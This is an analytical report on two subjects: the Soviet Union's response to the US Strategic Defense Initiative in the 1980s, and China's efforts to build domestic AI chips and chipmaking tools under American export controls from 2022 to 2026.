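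Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, made this charge within four days of the speech. The American ambassador in Moscow called his tone the sharpest from a top Soviet leader in some time (Hartman, 1983, *Andropov on President's Defense Speech*). Andropov argued that the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited both countries' missile defences, had linked defensive and offensive weapons. American intelligence agencies reasoned similarly about Soviet missile defences, which they thought would do little against a full American attack but could be valuable against a weakened retaliation. Reagan had conceded in the speech that defences paired with offensive weapons "can be viewed as fostering an aggressive policy".

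Soviet officials also feared that SDI's weapons, which they called "space-strike weapons", could hit targets on the ground. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader in March 1985, wrote to Reagan that June that the new systems could carry out a first strike "practically instantly". Westwick (2008), in *The strategic offense initiative?*, argues that historians have paid too little attention to this fear. The fear had some technical basis. In May 1985 two American analysts, Albert Latter and Ernest Martinelli, calculated that lasers powerful enough for missile defence could burn down a city in minutes. Physicists who briefed the State Department the next year disagreed, judging lasers inefficient at starting fires and ineffective against missile silos. They thought nuclear weapons would be far more useful to an attacker.

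The physicists' view was probably the better guide to American plans, but Soviet officials judged weapons by what they could do, and many remembered the German surprise attack of June 1941. Savranskaya (2025), in *Review Essay 124*, describes their fear of a "blitzkrieg from space".

### Diplomacy and the first technical studies

In August 1983 Andropov told visiting American senators that the Soviet Union would stop testing anti-satellite weapons, and his government proposed a treaty to ban weapons in space. Bateman (2023), in *The Enduring Impact of Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative*, points out that such limits would have held back SDI, because anti-missile and anti-satellite weapons use much of the same technology. The Reagan administration concluded that this was the Soviet aim.

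The best evidence on Soviet motives comes from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry. Podvig uses them to reconstruct the Soviet response in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, and doubts that SDI prompted the August proposals. The Soviet Union had sought limits on space weapons before. The commission that coordinated Soviet weapons development had about 20 meetings planned for the third quarter of 1983, none about SDI. Still, Andropov was much keener on anti-satellite limits than Soviet negotiators had been in the late 1970s, so SDI may have made such limits more attractive.

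Soviet negotiators walked out of arms control talks in November 1983, when the United States began deploying new missiles in Europe, and returned in March 1985. Some American accounts credit SDI with bringing them back. Podvig objects that they returned with essentially the same positions they had held in 1983. If their main goal had been to limit SDI, they would presumably have offered concessions on missiles in exchange.

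Meanwhile, Soviet scientists studied whether SDI could work. A government commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that neither country was likely to deploy even prototype beam weapons before about 2000. Soviet engineers had already spent years developing Terra-3, a laser meant to destroy incoming warheads, but the government cancelled it in 1978 because it fell short of the required performance.

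The debate continued after the Velikhov finding. Internal reports recommended further research on beam weapons, which helped those who wanted a Soviet programme. Some officials also feared that the United States might deploy a defence before testing was finished. According to the CIA's November 1987 paper *The Soviet Negotiating Position on SDI*, Soviet negotiators reminded their American counterparts in early 1985 that the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki had been prototypes.

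### A Soviet version of SDI

On 15 July 1985 the Soviet leadership approved a large, two-part research programme on missile defence and space weapons. The programme aimed to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the country needed a multilayered defence, but the leadership did not commit to deploying one. This was the high point of the symmetric response.

D-20, run by the Ministry of Radio Industry, covered ground-based defences. Its main project was A-135, a new version of the missile defence system that had protected Moscow for two decades and was then the only one in service anywhere. The ministry also planned a mobile system called S-550 for especially important sites. Another project, Sambo, was to protect missile silos by throwing metal rods into the path of warheads just above the silos.

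SK-1000 belonged to the Ministry of General Machine Building, which made missiles and spacecraft. It included research on beam weapons that could destroy missiles in flight, but its most advanced projects were weapons against satellites:

- Skif was a laser in orbit.
- Kaskad was a set of interceptors in orbit.
- Kamin was a space mine, a satellite that would stay near its target and explode on command.
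- Naryad-V would use converted SS-19 missiles to launch interceptors from the ground.

Few of these projects were new. Skif dated from 1976, and the government had first approved A-135 in 1978. SK-1000 also covered almost every Soviet launcher and satellite then in development, including the Mir space station and Energiya, a huge rocket designed to carry the Soviet space shuttle. Podvig thinks the ministries bundled these with responses to SDI because that made their funding more secure.

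The defence industry usually argued that the Soviet Union needed whatever the United States was building. This argument had already worked for Kontakt, an anti-satellite missile to be launched from a MiG-31 fighter. The government approved Kontakt on 27 November 1984, two weeks after the second test of a similar American weapon that was not part of SDI. The defence industry normally made such decisions without considering whether missile defences would make a nuclear war more likely, and the political and military leaders who feared that they would had little influence.

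### Reykjavik and the Skif launch

Gorbachev wanted to reduce nuclear arsenals, but his defence industry told him that he could not do so while SDI continued. He needed American limits on SDI to overcome that objection. Podvig (2013) describes this as, in effect, asking for American help in restraining the Soviet military-industrial complex.

In Reykjavik, Iceland, in October 1986, Gorbachev and Reagan agreed that they could eliminate all their nuclear weapons, but Gorbachev insisted that the United States confine SDI to the laboratory. Reagan refused. He offered to share the technology with the Soviet Union, but Gorbachev did not believe him, since the United States would not even share its technology for milk factories, and they left without a deal.

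After the Reykjavik summit, Gorbachev had a political reason to avoid testing weapons in space. The Ministry of General Machine Building was preparing to launch Skif-DM, a mock-up of the laser station, 37 metres long and weighing about 80 tonnes. In 1985 the government had wanted it in orbit as soon as possible, even with little working equipment on board. Its builders later added a radar, a low-power laser and a set of targets to release and track. By early 1987, testing this equipment in orbit would have embarrassed a government that was asking the United States not to test weapons in space. In February officials cancelled the experiments that resembled weapon tests.

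The Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, approved the launch at the last moment. On 15 May 1987 the Energiya rocket worked well, but the spacecraft was pointing the wrong way when it fired its own engines, and it fell into the Pacific. The failure probably spared Gorbachev a diplomatic problem. By September all work on the spacecraft's successor had stopped, though nobody had formally cancelled the project.

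### The countermeasures of 1987

Two days after the Reykjavik meeting, the Politburo asked the military and the defence industry to speed up work on countermeasures. In July 1987 they presented two programmes to the Defence Council, a committee of senior civilian and military leaders, and the government approved them soon afterwards. Protivodeystviye ("counteraction") would help Soviet missiles survive an attack and get through a missile defence. Kontseptsiya-R ("Concept R") would attack the satellites used in that defence.

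The engineers planned to interfere with each phase of interception:

- **A shorter boost phase.** Faster-burning engines would leave less time to detect and hit a missile. American intelligence agencies thought that the Soviet Union could cut the burn time to less than about two minutes within five to seven years, though perhaps at the cost of payload or accuracy.
- **Protection against lasers.** A coating would absorb heat, and spinning the missile would spread a laser's energy over more of its surface. Huber estimated that spinning would triple the time needed to burn through.
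- **Decoys.** In space, where there is no air to slow it, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. Interceptors might waste their shots on balloons unless sensors could tell them apart.
- **Gliding and manoeuvring warheads.** An ordinary warhead follows a predictable arc through space. A glider would fly through the upper atmosphere for most of the way, where it would be harder to detect and intercept.
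- **Anti-satellite weapons.** These would destroy the sensors and interceptors in orbit. The attacker would not need to hit them all, because only a few would be over the launch sites at any moment.
- **Several second stages.** The SS-18, the heaviest Soviet missile, would carry eight small second stages instead of one, and the SS-24 between five and ten. They would separate while still climbing, so a defence aimed at rising missiles would suddenly face many more targets.

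Extra second stages could help more warheads get past a defence. Suppose that 100 missiles with eight warheads each face 200 interceptors that never miss but cannot reach a missile until its second stage has separated. If each missile has one second stage, the defence has 100 targets and destroys them all. If each has eight, with one warhead per stage, the defence has 800 targets and can destroy only 200, so 600 warheads get through. This result depends on timing, because a defence that could hit the missiles before the stages separated would still have only 100 targets.

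### Cost-exchange

In a contest between attack and defence, the side with the better technology can still lose if it has to spend too much. The cost-exchange ratio compares the cost of improving an attack with the defender's cost of cancelling that improvement. In 1985 Paul Nitze, who had worked on the Gaither report in 1957 and now advised Reagan on arms control, argued that the United States should deploy SDI only if adding to the defence was cheaper than adding to the attack.

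In the made-up example, suppose that converting a missile costs $5 million and an interceptor costs $2 million. The attacker spends $500 million to convert 100 missiles, and the defender must spend $1.2 billion on another 600 interceptors, or 2.4 times as much. If the interceptors are in orbit and only one in ten is within range at any moment, the defender needs 6,000 extra interceptors instead of 600, which would cost $12 billion. Each interceptor would then have to cost less than about $83,000 for the defender to spend less than the attacker.

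Real costs were much harder to estimate. For the CIA's *Soviet SDI Response Options* (1987), analysts priced what existing Soviet factories could produce in ten years, in 1982 roubles:

| Response | What the Soviet Union could buy | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overwhelm the shield | ICBMs carrying about 11,500 warheads | 73 billion |
| Fly under it | 320 bombers, their tankers and 7,700 cruise missiles | About 33 billion |
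| Attack its satellites | 200 converted SS-20 missiles | About 3 billion |
| | 60 space mines | About 6 billion |
| | 700 to 1,200 interceptors based on Moscow's older missile defence | 16 to 25 billion |
| Build a Soviet shield | 3,200 interceptors based on the ground | About 50 billion |

The CIA did not judge whether any of these would work, so its figures do not give a cost-exchange ratio, but they suggest why the Soviet Union came to prefer attacking satellites to matching SDI. Soviet estimates also supported this preference, putting the cost of Kontseptsiya-R at about 5 percent of D-20's and less than 1 percent of SK-1000's. Podvig wrote in 2013 that countermeasures in general would cost no more than 5 percent as much as the Soviet version of SDI, but his later article applies the figure only to Kontseptsiya-R, which did not include the changes to missiles.

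Huber thought that critics of SDI made countermeasures sound too easy. A coating that protects a missile from one kind of laser does nothing against an interceptor that collides with it. A decoy has to match a warhead's shape, temperature and movement to fool many sensors. Even a partly effective shield would leave Soviet commanders unsure which targets their warheads would reach. These are reasonable objections to any single countermeasure, and a serious Soviet response would have needed several. But Huber was comparing countermeasures that mostly used existing technology with American weapons that were still ideas, such as a laser powered by a nuclear explosion.

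SDI's managers later tried to lower the cost of defence relative to attack with Brilliant Pebbles, thousands of small interceptors that would orbit separately instead of being grouped in large, vulnerable stations. All three tests of the interceptors between 1990 and 1992 failed to some degree. In 1993 President Bill Clinton cut their funding and redirected missile defence towards ground-based systems.

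### What the Soviet Union built

The Soviet Union built almost none of the special countermeasures for its missiles. Podvig describes them as contingency plans, for use if the two countries failed to agree on arms reductions or the United States left the ABM Treaty. The timing was also wrong, because the armed forces had begun receiving a new generation of missiles around 1983 and would not replace it until the mid-1990s. Engineers could save their best ideas for the next generation. The CIA expected a similar delay, because a major purchase would have disrupted the five-year economic plan that ran to 1990.

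Several weapons against satellites and one missile defence got further:

| Programme | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| IS-MU, an improved version of an existing anti-satellite weapon | In service from April 1991 to August 1993 |
| Naryad-V, interceptors on converted SS-19 missiles | One test in November 1990, which did not enter orbit |
| Kontakt, the missile for the MiG-31 | The interceptor never flew |
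| Kaskad and Kamin, interceptors and mines in orbit | No flight tests; work probably stopped soon after 1991 |
| A-135, the Moscow missile defence | Experimental service from December 1989; interceptors in place by 1992 |

IS-MU survived several attempts by the Foreign Ministry to cancel it. Its supporters in industry argued that the Soviet Union would need it to destroy SDI satellites or as a bargaining chip. By the time it entered service, Gorbachev had dropped his demand for limits on SDI.

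The longest-lived project was Albatros, an ICBM that would carry a gliding warhead. Its design bureau was the only Soviet missile bureau without a new ICBM in development, and SDI gave it a reason to ask for one. The government approved Albatros in February 1987 and cancelled the missile in September 1989, but the bureau kept the glider and flew it twice in 1990. Russia tested the glider again in 2004 in response to a newer American missile defence, and put a descendant, Avangard, into service in 2019.

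The missile half of Albatros led to the Topol-M ICBM. In 1989 the government asked two other bureaus to develop a single-warhead ICBM called Universal, with one bureau working on a silo version and the other on a mobile version. The silo version was ready for flight tests when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. A Moscow bureau took over both versions and finished the missile as Topol-M. Russia placed the first two in silos in 1997, and the first regiment with mobile launchers entered service in 2006. SDI therefore contributed to one of Russia's main missiles, but so did a design bureau's search for work and the normal need to replace old weapons.

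### Did SDI bankrupt the Soviet Union or end the Cold War?

Those who credit SDI with winning the Cold War can point to what the Soviet Union feared it would have to spend, even if it spent little. They can argue that SDI made continued competition look hopeless and that Gorbachev sought agreements and reforms as a result. In November 1987 the CIA thought Moscow had little confidence that it could compete with the United States in space defences for at least ten years. A large response would need microelectronics and advanced machine tools that Gorbachev also needed to modernize civilian industry. The CIA saw an arms agreement as a major part of his plan for holding down military spending. Savranskaya, who is generally sympathetic to Gorbachev's view of SDI, agrees that he knew the Soviet Union would lose an arms race in space and that this was one reason he feared the programme.

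That argument is more plausible than the claim that SDI bankrupted the Soviet Union by making it spend too much. By late 1987, the CIA had found no major new weapons purchases in response to SDI. It had reports of large increases in research funding, including a fivefold rise for "space defense" in 1984, but judged that these had not held back Gorbachev's industrial programme. According to Podvig, the most expensive parts of D-20 and SK-1000 predated SDI, and most of the rest existed only on paper. He warns that figures for Soviet military spending are very unreliable, so he relies mainly on what the Soviet Union tested and deployed. That evidence cannot show the exact cost, but a crash programme large enough to bankrupt the country would surely have produced more hardware.

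The order of events also counts against the argument from fear. In Podvig's documents, the efficiency of military programmes and the transfer of resources to civilian use became prominent topics only in about 1988, after the main decisions on SDI. Gorbachev made his largest concession when he was becoming less worried about SDI. At Reykjavik he had refused any agreement without limits on the programme. In February 1987 he dropped this condition for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which he and Reagan signed that December. Bateman finds that Gorbachev wanted to slow the arms race as part of his economic reforms, and that his advisers had convinced him that countermeasures would be affordable. Pressure from SDI was not a significant factor in the decision.

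Another explanation is the influence of Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident whom Gorbachev had released from internal exile in December 1986. Sakharov told a Moscow forum in February 1987, with Gorbachev present, that the Soviet Union should stop making arms reductions depend on SDI. Westwick doubts that a man just back from seven years of exile could have changed national policy so quickly.

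Westwick also shows that Soviet opposition to SDI continued after 1987. At their summit that December, Gorbachev told Reagan that SDI was a waste of money but that he would not try to stop it. Yet the following May he was still warning that it could lead to weapons able to hit the ground from space. Until September 1989, the Soviet Union refused to agree to cut long-range nuclear weapons without limits on SDI. Even then it reserved the right to leave the future treaty if the United States deployed defences in space. So Podvig may overstate how confident Soviet leaders had become by the summer of 1987. But if they were still worried, SDI was also still delaying an agreement, which makes it harder to argue that it ended the Cold War.

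The evidence doesn't rule out a smaller effect. The prospect of a costly technological race may have strengthened Gorbachev's belief that the Soviet economy needed reform and that the country needed a calmer relationship with the United States, though he had many other reasons to believe both. Podvig's documents show what the government ordered more clearly than what its leader privately feared, and they come largely from one official's papers. But SDI also gave the Soviet defence industry a reason to build more weapons and resist reductions, so overall it may well have delayed the agreements Gorbachev wanted.

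### Did Soviet leaders consider force?

Soviet fear of an American attack was high in 1983. Intelligence services had been watching for signs of a surprise nuclear strike since 1981, and the United States was about to deploy missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. Andropov's accusation about SDI fit this larger fear. The immediate danger was that Soviet leaders might mistakenly believe an attack was coming and strike first. SDI could not have triggered such a strike, because the United States had no shield in 1983 and did not expect to have one for years.

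A preventive attack on SDI would have meant destroying laboratories, test sites or rockets before the shield was ready. Neither Podvig nor the CIA papers report a Soviet proposal of this kind.

Soviet forces would need large numbers of new anti-satellite weapons only if the United States deployed a defence in space. Podvig does not cite an order saying when the weapons could be fired, but they were meant to clear a path for Soviet missiles, which makes sense only in a nuclear war. Attacking satellites first would also have removed the surprise from a Soviet first strike. Soviet engineers estimated that a Naryad-V interceptor would take between 30 minutes and seven hours to reach its target, depending on the orbit, and Huber pointed out that an attack on American satellites would warn the United States to launch its own missiles or put them on high alert.

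Space mines could have caused fighting even if neither government had decided to start a war. To work, the mines would have had to follow American satellites in peacetime. Huber proposed that the United States declare zones around its satellites and destroy any object that entered without permission. If both countries had gone ahead, a Soviet mine that drifted too close to a satellite could have started the fighting.

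## How has China built substitutes for the chips it cannot buy?

China has spent heavily on its own chip industry, pressed companies to buy domestic products and given the telecoms and electronics company Huawei a leading role in organizing suppliers. By mid-2026 Chinese companies had more than half of the domestic market for AI chips, but the country's leading AI developers still trained their models largely on Nvidia chips. The machines that print circuits have been the hardest to replace.

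### What the controls restrict

The American export rules of 7 October 2022 covered chips, chipmaking machines and people. Sellers needed a license to send China any chip that exceeded a set computing speed and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, and the government would normally refuse to grant one. Nvidia's A100 and H100, the standard chips for training large AI models, met both criteria.

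Sellers also needed a license for equipment going to Chinese factories that made advanced memory chips, or processors of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or newer. The nanometre figure no longer measures any part of the chip and only names a generation of manufacturing technology, with smaller numbers for newer generations. Americans needed a license to help such factories even when no American product was involved. Within days, American toolmakers pulled their engineers out of Chinese plants.

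Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which stayed within the rules because they exchanged data more slowly. Chinese companies bought hundreds of thousands of them, according to SemiAnalysis' *China AI and Semiconductors Rise*, which argued in 2023 that the Commerce Department had set its limits too loosely to stop Chinese progress. The department closed this gap that October and went on changing the rules:

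| Date | Change |
| --- | --- |
| December 2022 | Restrictions on the memory maker YMTC and the AI chip designer Cambricon |
| 2023 | Japanese and Dutch controls on some chipmaking machines |
| October 2023 | New performance limits that stop sales of the A800 and H800 |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more types of equipment, and restrictions on about 140 more companies |
| April 2025 | License requirement for Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for China; reversed that summer |
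| September 2025 | Extension to subsidiaries at least half-owned by restricted companies; postponed in November |
| January 2026 | Approval for sales of the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, under strict conditions |

From mid-2025, Washington loosened the controls on some chips but kept those on chipmaking machines. Many restrictions work through the Entity List, which names foreign companies that cannot receive certain American goods without a license. Huawei has been on it since May 2019 and its main manufacturer, SMIC, since December 2020. China could not buy the most advanced machines even before 2022. Their only maker, the Dutch company ASML, has never delivered one to China because the Dutch government withheld permission under American pressure.

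The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would go further by banning the sale of less advanced ASML machines to five leading Chinese companies and, more seriously, the servicing of machines they already own. It had not become law by August, when Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) pointed out that ASML machines already in China produce every advanced chip the country makes.

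### From design software to finished chip

Chinese companies design capable chips, but mostly with specialized software from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. The US government stopped sales of this software to China for about five weeks in 2025. TrendForce, a market research firm, reports that China has more than 100 developers of design software and about 3,600 chip design companies. But in March 2026, a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of several suppliers, including the design software maker Empyrean, called the Chinese chip tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak" and asked for consolidation.

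A lithography machine uses light to project the circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and the best of them, called immersion machines, print finer lines by putting water between the lens and the wafer. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. A factory without EUV can still make advanced chips by exposing the same layer several times (multiple patterning). But each extra exposure takes time and adds a chance of misalignment, which causes more chips to fail.

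China began producing its own immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking machines in 2026. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reports that Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, makes them and plans to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML supplies about 130 in a typical year. Nobody has published the Chinese machine's speed or accuracy. Many of its critical parts come from Japan, so another round of export controls could stop production. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase noted that making a handful of machines is very different from making ones that run reliably over thousands of wafers.

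China is much further from a working EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a prototype in a secure Shenzhen laboratory could generate EUV light but had not made a chip. Producing enough light is one of the main difficulties, because a brighter source exposes more wafers an hour. In October 2026 a Shanghai startup, Langdao Silex, presented a 15-watt light source (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). A team in Harbin has reached about 100 watts, compared with about 600 watts in ASML's production machines.

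Korean academics interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) suspected other motives for publicizing such prototypes. One thought China wanted to persuade the United States that its export controls were pointless, and another thought state-backed projects needed to show results and attract money.

Forecasts vary widely. The government wants the Shenzhen machine to produce chips by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. According to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026), the bank UBS thinks China is unlikely to develop EUV machines within a decade but could produce immersion DUV machines in high volume in two to five years. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* bases its estimates on how long ASML took, and puts commercial-scale DUV in the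 mid-2030s and EUV in the late 2030s. These dates are partly compatible, because a prototype could make its first chip many years before China has a machine that factories would want to buy. The later dates are therefore the better guide to when China could make cutting-edge chips in quantity.

For now, SMIC makes China's most advanced processors on ASML's immersion machines. Before October 2022, it had made a simple 7-nanometre chip for bitcoin mining. It later made the Kirin 9000S, a far more complex chip of the same generation, which appeared in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone in August 2023. SMIC's Taiwanese competitor TSMC had started making 7-nanometre chips in 2018, so *Semiconductors*, by MERICS, a German research institute on China, puts SMIC about five years behind.

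SMIC has since expanded its output more clearly than it has improved its technology. American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026) estimates that SMIC's two advanced factories in Shanghai can process about 70,000 wafers a month, and that China as a whole could approach 100,000 by the end of 2026 as other factories open. Some trade reports credit SMIC with a 5-nanometre process, but according to the paper, no known teardown of a product had clearly shown SMIC making such chips on a commercial scale as of early 2026. By then, TSMC had begun producing 2-nanometre chips.

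AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made by stacking memory chips so that data can move quickly. One defective layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer has a 98 percent chance of working, a stack of eight works 85 percent of the time and a stack of twelve only 78 percent. CXMT is the only company in mainland China with a well-documented path to making HBM in quantity. American Affairs expected its 2026 output to be mostly older types, with a limited start on HBM3, the type used in Nvidia's H100. Huawei has designed its own memory for the Ascend 950, its current AI chip, but has said little about how much it can produce.

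Packaging joins the processor to its memory. China is a leader in ordinary chip assembly and testing, but AI chips require much finer connections, and TSMC leads in that kind of packaging. Chinese companies have a strong reason to improve, because packaging several weaker processors together can partly make up for not having a more advanced one.

A substitute chip also needs software that programmers can use. Most AI software runs on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which developers have used since 2007. Huawei offers an alternative called CANN, but moving to it means rewriting and testing code that already works. The switch is less of a problem for running a finished model than for training a new one, when engineers constantly change the code. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek, for example, plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia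 to run its models. But developers like DeepSeek still train largely on Nvidia's chips, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

### Public money, mandates and Huawei

Much of China's chip policy predates the controls. The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, dates from 2014 and had a second phase in 2019. The third phase, in May 2024, was the largest at 344 billion yuan, or about $47.5 billion. MERICS puts the total for all three at more than 686 billion yuan. Corruption scandals have made officials slow to pay out the third phase's money.

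China's goal of making its own chips and chipmaking machines predates the US export controls. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015, called for domestic chips to meet 70 percent of Chinese demand by 2025. They met about 30 percent, according to *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The plan also called for a domestic immersion DUV lithography machine before 2025 and an EUV machine before 2030, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. China missed the DUV deadline.

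Before 2022, the main obstacle was Chinese companies' reluctance to buy domestic products. A chip factory can lose a great deal of money if one machine performs badly, and foreign machines were better. The export controls made American machines a risk too, because a factory that relied on them might suddenly lose access to spare parts. The Chinese government has also required new factory capacity to use at least 50 percent domestic equipment since the end of 2025, and in 2024 the industry ministry reportedly told telecoms operators to remove foreign chips from their networks by 2027.

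Beijing has also discouraged companies from buying the Nvidia chips that Washington allows. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, just as the United States was preparing to let sales resume. When the H200 became available, officials told companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary" and reportedly planned a cap on imports. Beijing was accepting less computing power now to guarantee customers for Chinese chipmakers and reduce its exposure to future bans.

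Local governments contribute too. Shenzhen set up a 5-billion-yuan chip fund in October 2025, and in January 2026 Zhejiang province set a target to design and make chips between 7 and 3 nanometres within five years. A new national venture capital fund may eventually invest up to 1 trillion yuan in advanced technologies, including chips and AI, over 15 to 20 years.

Huawei became central to this effort after American sanctions cut it off from many of its suppliers in 2019. American Affairs describes a network of about 2,000 companies around it, including some 30 organizations working on lithography. Huawei invests in suppliers, coordinates the EUV project and is building its own factories in Shenzhen. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, wants China to be about 70 percent self-sufficient in chips by 2028.

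Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who oversees chip policy, and the state planning agency support this arrangement politically. The industry ministry, which supervises the Big Fund, thinks Huawei has too much influence. Other companies are also wary. SMIC has had to stretch its machines to make Huawei's most demanding designs, often with poor results, while other Chinese chip designers compete for the same factory capacity. One company can coordinate suppliers more quickly than several ministries, but it may also favour its own products.

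### What the Chinese industry produces

Huawei does not publish its output of AI chips. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as the year before. American Affairs gives an upper bound of about three million AI chips a year for the whole country, assuming 100,000 wafers with 30 working chips each. It expects China to have the capacity to make about that many wafers a month by the end of 2026, so factories could make more AI chips if they used less capacity for phones and had enough memory. Each 910C contains two processors, so three million chips would make 1.5 million 910Cs.

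Output depends heavily on yield, the share of chips that work. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that Huawei's yield on its latest AI chips had risen in a year from 20 percent to nearly 40 percent, which nearly doubles the number of working chips the same machines can produce. Production figures from before 2025 are a poor measure of Chinese manufacturing, though, because TSMC had unknowingly made some of Huawei's processors for an intermediary.

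Supply was still short in 2026. Huawei raised the price of the Ascend 950DT by 60 percent, citing a shortage of components.

The chips are also weaker than Nvidia's. The 910C runs language models at an estimated 60 to 70 percent of the speed of Nvidia's H100, released in 2022 (Hart, 2026, *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift*). By the companies' own figures, the newer Ascend 950 can do 2 quadrillion operations a second in 4-bit arithmetic, a fast but imprecise format, and Nvidia's B300 can do about 15 quadrillion. Huawei plans to double the 950's speed with the Ascend 960 in 2027 and double it again with the 970 in 2028. The 970 would then reach 8 quadrillion, about half the speed of the B300, which Nvidia was already selling in 2025.

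Huawei tries to compensate for weaker chips by connecting more of them. It says its system will soon link up to 100,000. The cluster can be very powerful, but it needs more electricity and more chips to do the same work, and China is short of chips.

Sales figures look better for China. TrendForce projected that domestic companies would have 50 percent of the Chinese AI chip market in 2026, and their share had passed that level by July, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026). In September Huawei said that its Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026). Some analysts expect domestic companies to eventually supply 90 percent of the market.

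Chinese chipmakers' market share can rise without their production rising. Suppose Chinese companies sell one million chips and foreign companies sell two million, giving Chinese companies a third of the market. If foreign sales fall to one million, the Chinese share rises to half even though Chinese companies sell no more chips than before. The American and Chinese governments have both restricted Nvidia's sales in China, so part of the rise in Chinese companies' share comes from lower foreign sales. But Chinese chipmakers gain revenue either way, and can spend it on improving their products. The Soviet ministries that worked on countermeasures to SDI had no commercial customers, and most of their projects ended when the state lost interest.

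China's equipment makers have advanced more evenly. Their share of Chinese chip factories' equipment purchases rose from about 10 percent to 35 percent in the three years to 2025. They had over 40 percent of the market for machines that etch wafers or coat them with thin films, but only 18 percent of the market for lithography machines, mostly older types. Naura, the largest Chinese equipment maker, became the fifth largest in the world.

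### Did the controls speed up self-reliance or hold China back?

CSIS argues that the controls mainly sped up China's replacement of foreign technology. American Affairs goes further and says that the strategy of cutting China off at "choke points" has failed. But Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary when the controls began, said in 2024 that they were working and that Chinese chips were years behind American ones.

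The controls could have made China both more self-reliant and less capable in AI, at least for some years. Without them, Chinese companies would probably have bought more Nvidia chips and ASML machines, which would have given them more computing power but left Chinese suppliers with fewer customers. The lasting effect depends on whether Chinese products eventually match the foreign ones they replaced.

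Either effect is hard to measure because the October 2022 rules hit the whole Chinese chip industry at once, leaving no unaffected group of similar Chinese companies for comparison. Researchers have therefore studied narrower restrictions.

The strongest evidence that controls encourage innovation comes from an older rule. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, studied a 2007 American restriction on goods that the Chinese military could use. They compared companies that had imported the restricted products with companies that had imported only products in the 18 categories that officials dropped from a draft list of 77. The affected companies' imports of the restricted products from the United States fell by about 90 percent from earlier levels. Their research spending rose by 49 percent and their patent applications by 41 percent. Chinese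 suppliers of the restricted goods filed more than four times as many related patents as before.

The comparison is careful, but officials chose the 18 products by considering their military usefulness, the size of American exports and whether other countries sold them. Companies that bought the more military goods might therefore have increased their research anyway as Chinese defence spending grew. The study also compares companies with one another, so it cannot show whether China as a whole innovated more or whether engineers moved to the affected companies. Patents are also a better measure of inventive effort than of the ability to make a chip with billions of transistors.

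The Entity List seems to have hurt the companies on it. In the World Bank paper *Technological Decoupling?*, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) matched 182 Chinese companies on the list with similar companies that were not, and found that being listed reduced both the number and the quality of their patents. The entire decline came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. Companies in fields that supplied technology to the sanctioned ones filed slightly more patents, which fits Liu and colleagues' finding about suppliers. The data end in 2021, before the chip controls.

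Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, used financial records up to 2024 and found that listing reduced revenue by 58 percent, employment by 33 percent and assets by 36 percent. It had no clear effect on companies' solvency, so most shrank without failing. The researchers could not tell whether companies had moved business to new, unlisted affiliates. If many did, the true losses were smaller. They also cite several studies in which listed companies increased their research or patenting, contrary to the World Bank's result. A company can do more research while selling less, and Chinese subsidies can reward patents of little value.

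China may have been getting less knowledge from abroad. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that American patent applications in China fell by 12 to 40 percent in restricted fields compared with others, while applications by Chinese inventors at home did not fall significantly. But American companies may only have seen less reason to protect inventions they could no longer sell there.

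Trade data show that China kept buying foreign chipmaking equipment despite the controls. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, found that American chip exports to China fell after the restrictions but that exports of chipmaking equipment from the European Union, Japan and Singapore rose. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* reports that leading toolmakers more than doubled the share of their revenue from Chinese state-owned companies between 2022 and 2024. China was stocking up on foreign machines as it developed its own, so much of the growth in its chip output since 2022 reflects foreign equipment and is little evidence of what Chinese toolmakers could do alone.

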